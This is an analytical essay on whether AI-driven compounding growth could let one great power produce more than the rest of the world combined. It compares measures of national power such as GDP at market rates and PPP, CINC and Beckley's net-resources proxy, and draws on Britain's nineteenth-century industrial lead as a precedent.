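# Could one AI-era power outgrow the others? Compounding growth and the balance of power

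## What would it mean for one state to outgrow the others?

A state outgrows the world when it comes to produce more than all other states combined through economic growth rather than conquest. No state is close to doing so. The United States, the largest economy at market exchange rates, produces about 25 per cent of world output, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. But economies that grow at different rates diverge in size, and some researchers now ask whether AI could make today's great powers diverge enough for one to become larger than the rest of the world combined.

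When industrialisation began, the countries that took it up pulled away from the others, which historians call the Great Divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, asks whether AI will bring a second one. It gives no firm answer and mostly sets aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. The first divergence separated countries with factories from those without them. A divergence among great powers would be stranger, because the contenders all have industry and laboratories already, and most have nuclear weapons.

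People have long observed that unequal growth changes the balance of power between states. In 1918, Lenin recalled how weak Germany had been compared with England fifty years earlier, and Japan compared with Russia, and thought it inconceivable that the ranking would stay the same for another ten or twenty years. Kennedy (2023) quotes the passage in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, which looks back on his well-known history of the subject. He holds that a state's military position abroad depends on its productive capacity at home, relative to that of other states. The ranking keeps changing because growth rates differ, and new techniques and forms of organisation help some societies more than others. It can change without a war. The European Union's share of world GDP, for example, fell from 27 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers.

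### Why growth might be the change that remains

War and revolution have often changed the balance of power faster than growth has. The Habsburg empire broke up at the end of the First World War, the Allies destroyed the fascist powers in 1945, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Growth is worth examining by itself because, in a world with advanced AI, war and revolution might no longer be able to change that balance.

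AI could make a regime less likely to collapse from within. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can desert him. AI could take over their jobs. A ruler with drones, robots and administrative systems built to obey would have much less to fear from a mutiny, and AI surveillance would help him find dissenters early. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce from that copy, so that loyalty need not weaken over time. An *entrenched power* is a great power whose rulers or regime nobody inside the country can realistically remove, because AI does the policing, soldiering and administration. No government has reached this point yet.

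Conquest is the other route to dominance, and nuclear weapons deter it. A state that can answer an invasion with a nuclear strike is very hard to conquer, whatever the size of its economy. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a nuclear power with effective missile defences could strike first without fear of reprisal, and a state with a vastly larger economy might well be the one that could afford them. Outgrowing the others could therefore also make conquest easier.

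Even if regimes no longer fell and no state dared to invade another, the balance of power could still change because some economies grow faster than others. It could also change if alliances shifted or a state claimed new resources at sea or in space. Forethought considers growth distinctive because a country could in principle become dominant this way without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm.

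### Powers, poles and output

A *great power* is a state with the military and economic strength to exert influence worldwide. Scholars disagree on the exact test. Some ask whether the state could hold its own for a while against the strongest state in a full conventional war. Kennedy relies more on economic size. He lists six powers that are great or nearly so (the United States, China, India, Russia, Japan and the European Union) and leaves out the United Kingdom because it has only 2.3 per cent of world GDP.

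*Polarity* is the number of great powers of roughly comparable strength. A multipolar system has three or more, a bipolar system two and a unipolar system one. Kennedy's list of six powers does not by itself show that the present world is multipolar, because the United States and China each far outweigh Russia or Japan. Scholars disagree about how to classify the present system.

Gross domestic product, or *GDP*, is the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Economists compare countries' GDPs at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for differences in local prices. GDP is an imperfect measure of power, but it is the usual one in this argument. The *growth differential* between two economies is the difference between their annual growth rates, in percentage points. An economy growing at 5 per cent has a differential of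 two points over one growing at 3 per cent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, whether it comes from technology, arms or wealth. Sytsma (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, proposes a narrower concept in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. A state has a decisive economic advantage when AI capability, the use of AI across the economy and investment reinforce one another, so that its lead widens without further luck or effort and the follower's policies can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma distinguishes having this capacity from intending to use it, since a government might have the means to dominate and never try.

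### Overtaking, leading and outproducing everyone

Talk of one country "winning" on growth tends to run together outcomes that lie a long way apart.

*Overtaking the leader* means that a rising state's economy becomes larger than the one that had been the largest. The United States overtook Britain, and Kennedy dates the end of Britain's lead to the early 1880s. He thinks China may already have overtaken the United States, though that depends on whether their economies are measured at purchasing power parity or at market exchange rates. One state can overtake another while both lose ground to everyone else.

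A state can *hold the largest share* of world output with well under half of it. The United States does so with a quarter. Among several well-matched powers, a state could do so with a fifth, and the others would together have four-fifths to use against it.

*Outgrowing the world* requires producing more than half of world output. If the leader produces less than that, the other states could in principle pool their economies and be larger. In Forethought's example, if a United States with 25 per cent of world output tried to act alone, the other states could form a trading bloc with 75 per cent. A leader with more than half could threaten to stop trading and would remain the larger economy even if the others all traded with each other, which would give it a strong position in any negotiation.

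A state could produce more than half of world output and still be unable to dominate the others. Forethought estimates that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half, yet they cannot dictate to China or Russia, partly because an alliance does not act as one state. A leader with 51 per cent of world output also faces rivals whose combined output nearly equals its own. At 90 per cent, it produces nine times as much as everyone else together, and at 99 per cent, ninety-nine times as much. The claim that growth alone could bring a decisive strategic advantage is far more plausible at 90 or 99 per cent than at 51. Even then, a small state with a few working nuclear missiles might keep its independence.

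### How compounding works

Suppose that two economies grow at steady rates g1 and g2. After t years the first has multiplied by e^(g1×t) and the second by e^(g2×t), where e is the constant 2.718... that describes continuous growth. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of their sizes:

R(t) = R0 × e^((g1−g2)t)

R0 is the ratio at the start. Only the difference between the growth rates appears in the exponent, so rates of 10 and 9 per cent separate two economies as fast as rates of 2 and 1 per cent. If the rates are equal, the exponent is zero and the ratio never changes. Forethought gives the example of an American economy eight times the size of the British one. As long as both grow at the same rate, the American economy stays eight times the size, although the gap in dollars keeps widening.

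The ratio doubles when the exponent reaches 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. This takes about 69 years with a growth differential of one percentage point (0.01 a year), about 23 years with three points, and about 139 years with half a point. These figures shift slightly if growth compounds annually rather than continuously.

Small differences in growth rates therefore produce large gaps over a lifetime, though it is easy to exaggerate how large. MacAskill and Moorhouse remark that if the American economy had grown by 1.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 2020, rather than around 3, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. The formula gives a smaller gap. A shortfall of 1.5 points a year over seventy years leaves an economy at a little over a third of the size it would have had, and Germany's economy in 2020 was nearer a fifth of America's. The European Union's share fell from 27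 to 14 per cent in 45 years. If growth alone moved the shares, then by the same formula the rest of the world must have grown about 1.8 points a year faster on average.

Ratios can be converted to world shares by treating the rest of the world as a single economy. A state with a quarter of world output is one-third the size of the rest. To reach half of world output, it must triple in size relative to the rest, and to reach 90 per cent it must grow 27-fold relative to the rest. The table shows how long it would take to reach each share from 25 per cent if the state's growth rate stayed above the rest of the world's by a constant margin.

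| Share of world output reached | Gain needed relative to the rest | Years at 1 point | Years at 3 points | Years at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3-fold | 110 | 37 | 11 |
| 90% | 27-fold | 330 | 110 | 33 |
| 99% | 297-fold | 569 | 190 | 57 |

If the United States grew one percentage point faster than the rest of the world every year for 70 years, it would still produce less than half of world output. Accelerating growth could greatly shorten the time needed, because the gap in growth rates might widen each year.

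The rest of the world is made up of economies that grow at different speeds, which makes outgrowing it harder than the table suggests. The fastest of them account for a rising share of its output, so its average growth rate climbs towards theirs. To outgrow the world, a state therefore has to outpace its fastest large rival as well as the average. For example, a leader with 25 per cent of world output might grow at 4 per cent a year, as does a rival of the same size, while the remaining half of the world grows at 1 per cent. At the start, the leader grows two points faster than the average of all the others. Yet it never passes 50 per cent of world output, because the rival is always the same size. The slow growers' share shrinks, and the world becomes bipolar.

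### What the thesis needs

Compounding can carry one great power past half of world output only if it keeps growing faster than the rest of the world. Most published estimates of AI's economic effect describe a single boost instead. Those that the Council of Economic Advisers collects, apart from one model in which machines do all human work, give the amount by which AI will raise the level of GDP, usually after about ten years. They range from about 1 per cent to 45 per cent. If one country with a quarter of world output gained the full 45 per cent, and no other country gained anything, its share would rise to about 33 per cent and then stay there. To raise its share further, it would have to keep growing faster than the others, and at the growth differences seen in recent history, reaching half would take decades.

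For one state to outgrow the others, they must also fail to copy what makes it grow. *Technological diffusion* is the spread of a technique from its originator to others through trade, copying, migration or theft, and Forethought treats it as the most serious objection to the idea that one state could outgrow the rest. A laggard that can adopt a finished technology avoids the cost of inventing it. Sytsma describes two views of how this applies to AGI. One is that AGI will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with only the speed in question. The other is that the leader could use its early advantage to impose lasting limits on what its rivals can do.

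One state can outgrow the others only if they don't stop it. Rivals can read growth statistics, and they might respond with embargoes, sabotage, a counter-alliance or war. Forethought sets military intervention aside to study the economics, so its conclusions apply only if the losing side does not intervene militarily. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower's countermeasures achieve much more while the gap is still small. That gives a worried government a reason to act early, before it can know whether the other side's lead would have lasted.

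## How is national power measured, and what does GDP miss?

Power in international politics is a state's ability to get other states to act as it wishes. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so scholars count the resources that ought to confer it. *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier lists of these resources. The French sociologist Raymond Aron named more than twenty factors, including the spirit of the people involved. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, gave a shorter list of population, territory, natural resources, economic capability, military strength, political stability and competence. When each of two states leads on some items, ranking them requires a formula for combining the items. For the United States and China, the choice of formula largely determines which one ranks as stronger.

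### Two ways to convert GDP

The simplest measure of national power is GDP, but the United States measures its GDP in dollars and China in yuan, so comparing them requires a conversion rate. Suppose a haircut costs 30 dollars in Ohio and 70 yuan in Hunan, and a dollar trades for 7 yuan. The Hunan haircut adds 10 dollars to China's GDP at the market exchange rate, but 30 dollars at purchasing power parity (PPP), which values the same service equally in both countries. Many services cost less in poorer countries, so PPP makes those countries' economies look larger than market exchange rates do.

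Market exchange rates suit questions about what a state can buy abroad. Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, gives the example of two powers competing to put a naval base on a South Pacific island. The island's government will compare the dollar and yuan offers at the current exchange rate, and low prices inside China won't make the yuan offer worth more to it. Frankel would also use market rates to judge the force of financial sanctions or a country's leverage in trade talks. He accepts PPP for comparing living standards.

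PPP is a better measure than market exchange rates when a state buys at home. China pays for its soldiers' wages, food and barracks at domestic prices, so the same number of dollars supports more soldiers there than in the United States. The same is largely true of a warship built with domestic steel and labor, but the navy pays world prices for any imported engines. Military budgets mix both kinds of spending, so neither conversion fits them exactly.

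The economist Paul Krugman prefers PPP for comparing economic power, and by that measure he ranks China's economy first. According to Frankel, Krugman's main reason is that PPP smooths out swings in exchange rates. Frankel replies that PPP figures swing too. The World Bank's International Comparison Program collects the underlying prices only every three to six years, and the Bank fills the gaps with national growth statistics. The program's survey for 2005 cut the estimate of China's GDP by 40 per cent, the next raised it by 21 per cent, the one for 2017 cut it by 16 per cent, and the latest, for 2021, raised it by 5 per cent. The 2017 survey put China ahead of the United States by $19.617 trillion to $19.519 trillion, according to Project Syndicate's *Who Has the World's Largest Economy?*, a gap of half of one per cent and far smaller than any of these revisions.

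Frankel refutes the argument from stability but does not show that market exchange rates measure what a country can produce for itself. In a long war or an arms race, that may matter more than what it can buy from others.

Comparisons at market exchange rates can also mislead about growth. China's official growth rate for 2024 was 5 per cent, well above America's, yet charts at market rates showed China falling further behind. Noahpinion's *How do we measure whether China's economy is "ahead" of America's?* attributes the discrepancy to the method of comparison, not to any doubt about the Chinese figure. The ratio of two countries' GDPs at market rates changes with inflation and the exchange rate as well as with real growth. The compounding formula for two economies uses real growth rates, so over a few years the ratio can move in the opposite direction from the formula's prediction.

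### The Composite Index of National Capability

Political scientists who study war have mostly used a different measure, the *Composite Index of National Capability* (CINC), which David Singer and his colleagues introduced in 1972. It has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. For each component, the index takes the state's share of the world total. The score is the plain average of the six shares:

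CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel + energy + military spending + military personnel) / 6

A state with 10 per cent of the world total on every component scores 0.10. Three of the six components count people, so a populous state starts with a high score even if its people are poor. The steel and energy components favour states with heavy industry. China makes more than half of the world's steel, which adds about 0.09 to its score. Semiconductors, software and medicines add to a state's score only through the energy their makers use.

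On this index, China passed the United States in 1995, though Fisunoglu and colleagues remark that few people would argue that it really did. They also think the index grossly exaggerated Soviet strength before 1990, because it counted the Soviet Union's huge military effort as power but did not account for the strain on its economy. Because every score is a share of a world total, scores can also shift when states join or leave the data set, even if nothing else has changed. Small and Singer defended the equal weights by showing that other weights made little difference, but that is a weak defence if most of the six components favour large, heavily armed industrial states.

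### Gross and net resources

The political scientist Michael Beckley (2018) argued in *The Power of Nations* that the deeper fault of GDP and CINC is that they count what a state has without deducting what it must spend to keep going. He deducts three kinds of cost. Production costs include the materials an economy uses up and the damage it does, such as pollution. Welfare costs cover feeding, treating and educating the population, and security costs cover policing and protecting it. A state can use abroad only what remains, its *net resources*. A poor country with a billion people may have a very large GDP but very little left over.

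Nobody has good figures for all these costs over two centuries, so Beckley used a proxy:

net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person = GDP² / population

Beckley uses GDP to represent size and GDP per person to represent efficiency, assuming that a country that produces more per person also wastes less and has more to spare. He took the idea from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who wrote in 1976 that the volume of a nation's output does not by itself show its economic strength.

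Beckley tested the idea on long rivalries in which one side had more gross resources and the other more net resources: Britain against China from 1839, Japan against China from the 1870s, Germany against Russia before and during the First World War, and the United States against the Soviet Union. In each pair, the side with more net resources came out ahead. Qing China's economy was far larger than Britain's at the time of the First Opium War, but China lost to a modest British expedition.

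These cases are well chosen because the two measures favour different sides, so the outcomes can help show which measure is better. But there are only four, and each has other explanations. The Qing state was badly governed as well as poor, and Germany's victory over Russia owed something to a revolution. So Beckley also tested how often the side with the higher score had won in wars and lesser military disputes involving great powers over the past two hundred years. His proxy predicted the winner more often than GDP or CINC did. He then substituted it for the usual measures in recent studies from leading journals, and in most of them the statistical model fitted the data better.

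Any such success rate can prove only so much. States seldom start wars they expect to lose, so the record contains few of the most lopsided contests, and the winner of a dispute may have won because it cared more about the outcome. The test does show that income per head, which GDP alone leaves out, helps predict who wins.

Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020) make a more modest deduction in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*. Their *surplus domestic product* (SDP) is GDP minus the cost of keeping everyone at subsistence, which they set at three dollars a day per person:

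SDP = GDP − (3 dollars × 365 × population)

This deduction removes most of GDP for a country whose people live near subsistence, but very little for today's great powers. India has more than 1.4 billion people, so the deduction comes to about $1.5 trillion, or 8 per cent of its GDP at PPP. For China it is a little over 3 per cent. This explains why Fisunoglu and colleagues found that SDP and GDP give much the same picture of the great powers since 1980. SDP mainly corrects comparisons with the nineteenth century and with very poor countries, while Beckley's proxy changes the ranking at every level of income.

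The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also uses Beckley's formula as one of many indicators in its Asia Power Index, in the part that estimates countries' future resources.

Fisunoglu and colleagues dispute the assumption that poor societies cannot mobilise their people. Their example is North Vietnam, which was far poorer than South Vietnam but defeated it. They direct this criticism at SDP, but it applies more strongly to Beckley's proxy, which penalises poverty much more. Their own measure multiplies GDP by an index of *political extraction*, which runs from 0 to 1. To build the index, they estimate the most tax that a country with a given economic structure could collect, compare that with what its government does collect, and combine the result with life expectancy. The index correlates only loosely with income (0.43), as they expected, because they think some poor states are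 well organised and some rich ones are not. On the combined measure, China approached parity with the United States around 2019, partly because America's extraction score had fallen since 2010.

Fisunoglu and colleagues call this the most accurate of the measures they compare, because it matches what scholars already believe about the Soviet collapse and the American ascendancy that followed. Beckley's test against the outcomes of wars has limits, but it is harder to pass. For long-run comparisons, Fisunoglu and colleagues recommend plain GDP because it is simple, widely available and easier to forecast.

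Beckley's formula also gives wrong results when states are added together. If the United States absorbed China's whole economy and population without loss, its GDP would rise by two-thirds and its population would increase fivefold. By the formula, its net resources would fall by almost half, even though it had gained the world's second-largest economy. If the rest of the world is treated as one country of about eight billion people, the formula gives the United States, at market rates, more than two and a half times the net resources of everyone else combined. It would be absurd to conclude that the United States has already outgrown the world. The formula may be a fair way to compare two rivals, but it can't show whether one state outweighs all the others together.

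### The United States and China

The latest figures come from the October 2026 edition of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*. At market exchange rates, they put American GDP for 2026 at $32.64 trillion and Chinese GDP at $21.55 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). At PPP, China's GDP is $44.6 trillion, about 37 per cent larger than America's, according to VnEconomy's *20 nền kinh tế lớn nhất thế giới theo hai cách tính*, a Vietnamese ranking of the twenty largest economies by both methods. The two Chinese figures imply that prices in China average a little under half of American ones.

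The table applies each formula to these figures, with populations of 0.34 billion and 1.4 billion. A ratio above 1 means the United States is ahead.

| Measure | United States | China | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market rates | $32.6 trillion | $21.6 trillion | 1.5 |
| GDP at PPP | $32.6 trillion | $44.6 trillion | 0.73 |
| SDP at PPP | $32.3 trillion | $43.1 trillion | 0.75 |
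| GDP per person at market rates | $96,000 | $15,400 | 6.2 |
| GDP per person at PPP | $96,000 | $31,900 | 3.0 |
| GDP × GDP per person at market rates | – | – | 9.4 |
| GDP × GDP per person at PPP | – | – | 2.2 |

Depending on the measure, the United States is either a quarter smaller than China or more than nine times as strong. No plausible error in the GDP statistics could produce a range that wide. The United States ranks ahead on Beckley's proxy even at PPP, because the formula divides by population and China has four times as many people.

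The largest number in the table, the proxy's ratio of 9.4, is also the least stable, because the proxy squares GDP and so magnifies the effect of exchange rates. The IMF assumes that exchange rates, adjusted for inflation, will stay where they were in August 2026. If the yuan rose by 10 per cent against the dollar, the GDP ratio at market rates would fall from 1.5 to about 1.4 and the proxy's ratio would fall to about 7.8, even though neither country's industry or armed forces had changed.

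Measuring GDP at PPP also moves India from sixth place to third and Russia from eighth to fourth, ahead of Germany and Japan, according to VnEconomy. India's GDP at PPP is almost three times Germany's, but by Beckley's formula Germany has about twice India's net resources, even at PPP. That may be a fair estimate of which country could pay for a long campaign overseas, but none of these measures includes nuclear weapons, which India has and Germany does not.

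The choice of conversion also changes how far a state is from outgrowing the world. The threefold gain on everyone else that would take the United States to half of world output assumes market rates. At PPP, the IMF put world output for 2026 at about $223 trillion in its April edition, of which the United States has about 15 per cent and China about 20. The United States would then need to grow nearly sixfold relative to the rest of the world, and China fourfold. If the United States grew three percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, it would take about 36 years to reach half of world output at market rates and 59 years at PPP. With the same lead, China would take 53 years at market rates and 46 at PPP, so the choice of conversion also determines which country is closer.

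Measures of a country's size, of any kind, leave out what it makes and who depends on it. Frankel's example of economic power used for political ends is China's ability to cut its trading partners off from rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Rare earths are a tiny part of China's GDP, but a country that lost access to them and could not replace them would suffer far more than their price suggests.

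### When machines do the work

All these measures assume that people do the producing and fighting. If AI and robots took over most of that work, each measure would become inaccurate in a different way.

CINC would fare worst. A state that replaced half its soldiers with drones would lose points. Half of the index counts people, which would also cap the score of any country with a small population. A state with 4 per cent of the world's people, city-dwellers and soldiers, roughly America's share of population, could own every steelworks and power station on Earth and do all the world's military spending, and still score only 52 per cent. The energy component would hold up better than the others, because data centres and robots run on electricity.

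Beckley's proxy would fail in the opposite direction. GDP per person now partly reflects how well a society organises its workers, but in an automated economy it would mostly reflect how many people share the machines' output. Suppose two states each produce $100 trillion a year almost entirely by machine, one with 340 million people and the other with 1.4 billion. By Beckley's proxy, the state with fewer people is about four times as strong. Yet after covering subsistence for everyone, the two have nearly the same amount left, $99.6 trillion and $98.5 trillion. As output per person rises, the surplus approaches total GDP, which it cannot exceed, while the proxy keeps rising. SDP would therefore be the better measure in that world, although it makes little difference when comparing today's great powers.

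GDP would still measure output, but it would not deduct a new kind of running cost. It is a gross figure, so it includes the investment needed to replace worn-out equipment. Suppose an economy's machines are worth twice its annual GDP. If they wear out at 5 per cent a year, replacing them takes 10 per cent of GDP. If they are mostly computer chips and robots that wear out or become obsolete at 20 per cent a year, replacement takes 40 per cent. Beckley's case for deducting costs would therefore still apply after automation, but much of the deduction would be for maintaining machines.

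If machines provided local services, the gap between GDP at market exchange rates and GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP) would probably narrow. The gap exists largely because wages, and so the prices of those services, are lower in poorer countries. The cost of machine-provided services would depend more on chips and energy, and chips trade at world prices. Governments comparing themselves with their rivals might then look beyond GDP to physical quantities such as computing capacity and electricity supply. Those figures can mislead too, because an old chip does less than a new one, better software gets more work out of the same hardware, and a data centre in one country may belong to a company from another.

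Automation would also change how much rulers must spend on their own people. Governments today provide far more than subsistence, partly because they need healthy and educated workers, and partly because people who can strike, vote or revolt can demand it. An entrenched power, whose rulers rely on machines for labour and policing, would face much less of this pressure. Two such states with equal GDPs and populations could have very different amounts to spend on competing with other states, depending on how much their rulers chose to leave for their people.

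## How did Britain's industrial lead change the balance of power?

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and for most of the nineteenth century it was the leading naval and financial power. Its rise is the closest precedent for a country adopting a powerful technology before the others and outgrowing them. Britain grew faster than most large economies for over a century, but the annual margin was small, and at its peak it produced less than a tenth of world output.

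### How much faster Britain grew

Economic historians used to think that British growth took off suddenly. Around 1980, the standard estimate for 1801 to 1830 was 2.7 per cent a year, but it relied on older work that had corrected for inflation with an unsuitable price index. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley produced new estimates that showed a much more gradual acceleration, and in 2015 Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors put growth in the early nineteenth century slightly lower still.

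Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, uses the newer data to give annual growth rates of 0.85 per cent from 1760 to 1780, 1.48 per cent to 1800, 1.62 per cent to 1830, 2.36 per cent to 1856 and 2.38 per cent to 1873. These rates imply that the economy grew about six and a half times between 1760 and 1870, an average of 1.7 per cent a year. Crafts estimates that steam added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. Its contribution was so small because engineers took decades to develop it enough to affect the whole economy.

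Comparisons between countries usually rely on the economist Angus Maddison, who estimated GDP for much of the world over two thousand years. The table shows average annual growth from Maddison (2003), *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*. The rates for 1700 to 1820 are calculated from his GDP totals for those two years.

| GDP growth, % a year | 1700–1820 | 1820–1870 | 1870–1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.02 | 2.05 | 1.90 |
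| France | 0.50 | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| Germany | 0.56 | 2.00 | 2.81 |
| United States | 2.68 | 4.20 | 3.94 |
| China | 0.85 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| India | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| World | 0.52 | 0.93 | 2.11 |

From 1700 to 1820, Britain's economy grew about half a percentage point a year faster than those of France and the German lands, and less than a fifth of a point faster than China's. China's growth came from its population, which rose from 138 million to 381 million. Between 1820 and 1870, the German lands grew almost as fast as Britain. Research on Germany broadly supports these figures. Pfister estimates that German GDP grew by about 0.5 per cent a year in the eighteenth century, and *Economic Growth in Germany, 1500–1850* (Pfister 2022) finds that growth gradually accelerated from the late 1810s.

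Among the large economies, Britain outgrew China by the widest margin, 2.4 percentage points a year after 1820, and much of that gap came from the destruction of the Taiping civil war. Britain grew about half a point a year faster than the rest of the world before 1820 and 1.2 points faster from 1820 to 1870. If it had kept up the 1.2-point lead, it would have needed nearly two hundred more years to reach half of world output.

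Small differences in growth mattered because they lasted so long. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, find that income per head in Italy and Spain rose and fell for centuries without lasting gain. Britain and the Netherlands also grew only in bursts, but they mostly avoided deep declines between them. The Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China, roughly kept pace with both until about 1700. Then its income per head began to fall because its population grew faster than its farmland.

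Historians have disagreed about this date. Kenneth Pomeranz, who coined the term "Great Divergence", originally put the split around 1800, though he has since accepted an eighteenth-century date. Maddison thought western Europe had caught up with China in income per head in the fourteenth century and was twice as rich by 1820. Historians agree that the gap later became wide. On Maddison's figures, western Europe's income per head in 1913 was more than six times China's.

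### Manufacturing and GDP

Britain's share of world manufacturing rose much more than its share of world GDP. Most of the manufacturing figures in the next table are Paul Bairoch's estimates, taken from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. The 1913 figure is from another series, in Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*. The GDP shares are Maddison's.

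| Year | UK, % of world manufacturing | UK, % of world GDP | China, % of world manufacturing | China, % of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | – | 2.9 | – | 22.3 |
| 1750 | 1.9 | – | 32.8 | – |
| 1800 | 4.3 | – | 33.3 | – |
| 1820 | – | 5.2 | – | 32.9 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | – | 19.7 | – |
| 1870 | – | 9.0 | – | 17.1 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | – | 12.5 | – |
| 1900 | 18.5 | – | 6.2 | – |
| 1913 | 14.0 | 8.2 | – | 8.8 |

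Between 1750 and 1880, Britain's share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold. Its share of world GDP grew less, from probably a little under 4 per cent in 1750 to about two and a half times that by 1870.

Spinning machines could multiply the yarn that one worker produced, but most of the world's output came from farming and services, where the new machines at first made little difference. Britain also specialised, importing more of its food after it adopted free trade in 1846 and paying for it largely with manufactured goods. The IEA (2016), a free-market think tank in London, says that free trade and the cheap food and raw materials it brought helped give Britain the world's second-highest output per head in 1870, after Australia.

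Meanwhile, Asian manufacturing collapsed. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* gives Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head, on a scale where Britain in 1900 scores 100. China fell from 8 in 1750 to 3 in 1913, and India from 7 to 2. Many hand spinners and weavers could not compete with machine-made cloth, but farming continued, so each country's share of world GDP fell less than its share of world manufacturing.

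The twelvefold rise may be an exaggeration. Maddison warned that Bairoch's figures for Asia often came from "personal estimates" that he never published. The two series also imply that Britain's share of manufacturing in 1750 was only about half its share of GDP, which would make manufacturing less important in Britain than in the average economy. That is hard to believe of a country that already exported cloth across the Atlantic. If Bairoch overestimated Asian manufacturing in 1750, Britain started from a higher share and gained less. Even so, its share of manufacturing almost certainly rose much faster than its share of GDP.

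### Did Britain's share of world GDP rise eightfold?

Forethought states that Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and uses this to suggest how far AI might raise America's share. Maddison's figures do show an eightfold rise, from 1.1 per cent to 9.0 per cent, but between 1500 and 1870. The industrial revolution is usually dated from around 1760. Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's share rose about threefold.

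Maddison gives no figure for 1760. If Britain's share rose at a steady rate between 1700 and 1820, it was 3.9 per cent in 1760 and rose 2.3-fold by 1870. Crafts's growth rates, which are slower before 1760 and faster afterwards, imply a share of about 3.3 per cent in 1760 and a 2.8-fold rise by 1870. On either calculation, the industrial revolution less than tripled Britain's share. Most of the gain in percentage points came after 1760, but only because Britain's share had already more than doubled by then.

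The estimate for 1500 is also the least reliable. Broadberry and Zhai note that Maddison's early figures involved a lot of guesswork. His method of comparing price levels has held up better. Bolt, reporting on an update of the data, concludes that Maddison's 1990 benchmark prices still give the most plausible results.

Even a threefold rise in Britain's share of world output since 1700 overstates how much industry enriched the British. Their share of the world's population grew from 1.4 to 2.5 per cent over the same period, which accounts for about half of the rise. China's decline also raised Britain's share of output, which grew 1.7-fold between 1820 and 1870, but only 1.4-fold if China is left out of the world total.

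### How output became power

Britain's government could borrow more heavily than its rivals, and it used the money to fight France. By the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815, its debt was roughly twice the country's annual income. It had also introduced an income tax and paid more than £60 million in subsidies to its allies. Industry helped to support this borrowing, but the system for it predated industrialisation. Parliament had set up the Bank of England in 1694 to lend to the state, and in 1800 Britain had only about 4 per cent of world manufacturing.

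Industry had a more direct effect on war at sea. In the First Opium War, which began in 1839 after China seized and destroyed British merchants' opium, the East India Company sent the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer that needed only about six feet of water. It could attack forts from shallow channels and tow sailing warships against the wind and current. In 1842 a British fleet with several steamers went up the Yangzi and captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal carried grain north towards Beijing. China then made peace, giving up Hong Kong, opening five ports to British trade and agreeing to pay 21 million silver dollars.

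China's economy was more than six times the size of Britain's in 1820 on Maddison's figures, so total output cannot explain Britain's victory in the First Opium War. Beckley's proxy for net resources, GDP times GDP per person, does not fully explain it either. On the same figures, China was ahead on this proxy by more than two to one in 1820, and Britain was ahead by about three to one in 1870. If the ratio changed steadily, the two countries were about level in 1840, yet the war was very one-sided. Britain had ships and guns that China could not match, and it could choose where along the coast to attack.

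Britain never had that kind of superiority on the European continent. It needed Austria, Prussia and Russia to defeat Napoleon, and fewer than half the soldiers in Wellington's army at Waterloo were British. In 1864, when Britain was close to its industrial peak, it wanted to protect Denmark from Prussia and Austria. It had no army to match theirs and found no ally willing to fight, so it stayed out of the war. Prussia went on to unite Germany by 1871 without needing Britain's consent.

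Britain's warships could not occupy Berlin or Vienna, and it kept no mass conscript army. Its neighbours were also much closer to it economically than China was. In 1860, Britain manufactured about as much as France, the German lands and Russia combined. But in 1870 those three together had more than twice Britain's GDP, and they could conscript large armies from populations bigger than Britain's. Britain's best policy was therefore usually to support whichever coalition opposed the strongest continental state.

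### Keeping the technology at home

Britain tried to stop its industrial techniques from spreading. An act of 1719 made it a crime to recruit skilled artisans for work abroad. Artisans who had left and ignored an order to return could lose the right to inherit property in Britain. From 1750 to the 1780s, Parliament banned the export of more and more tools and machines, first in the textile trades and then in ironmaking.

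These laws were hard to enforce, because a skilled worker could memorize a machine's design. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 without revealing his trade. Within about a year he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his son John later founded a large ironworks near Liège. Smugglers also shipped machines in pieces or under false descriptions.

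Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824. It allowed some machinery exports under licence and lifted the remaining ban in 1843. By then many politicians thought that the restrictions mostly deprived British machine makers of foreign orders and encouraged other countries to build up their own engineering firms.

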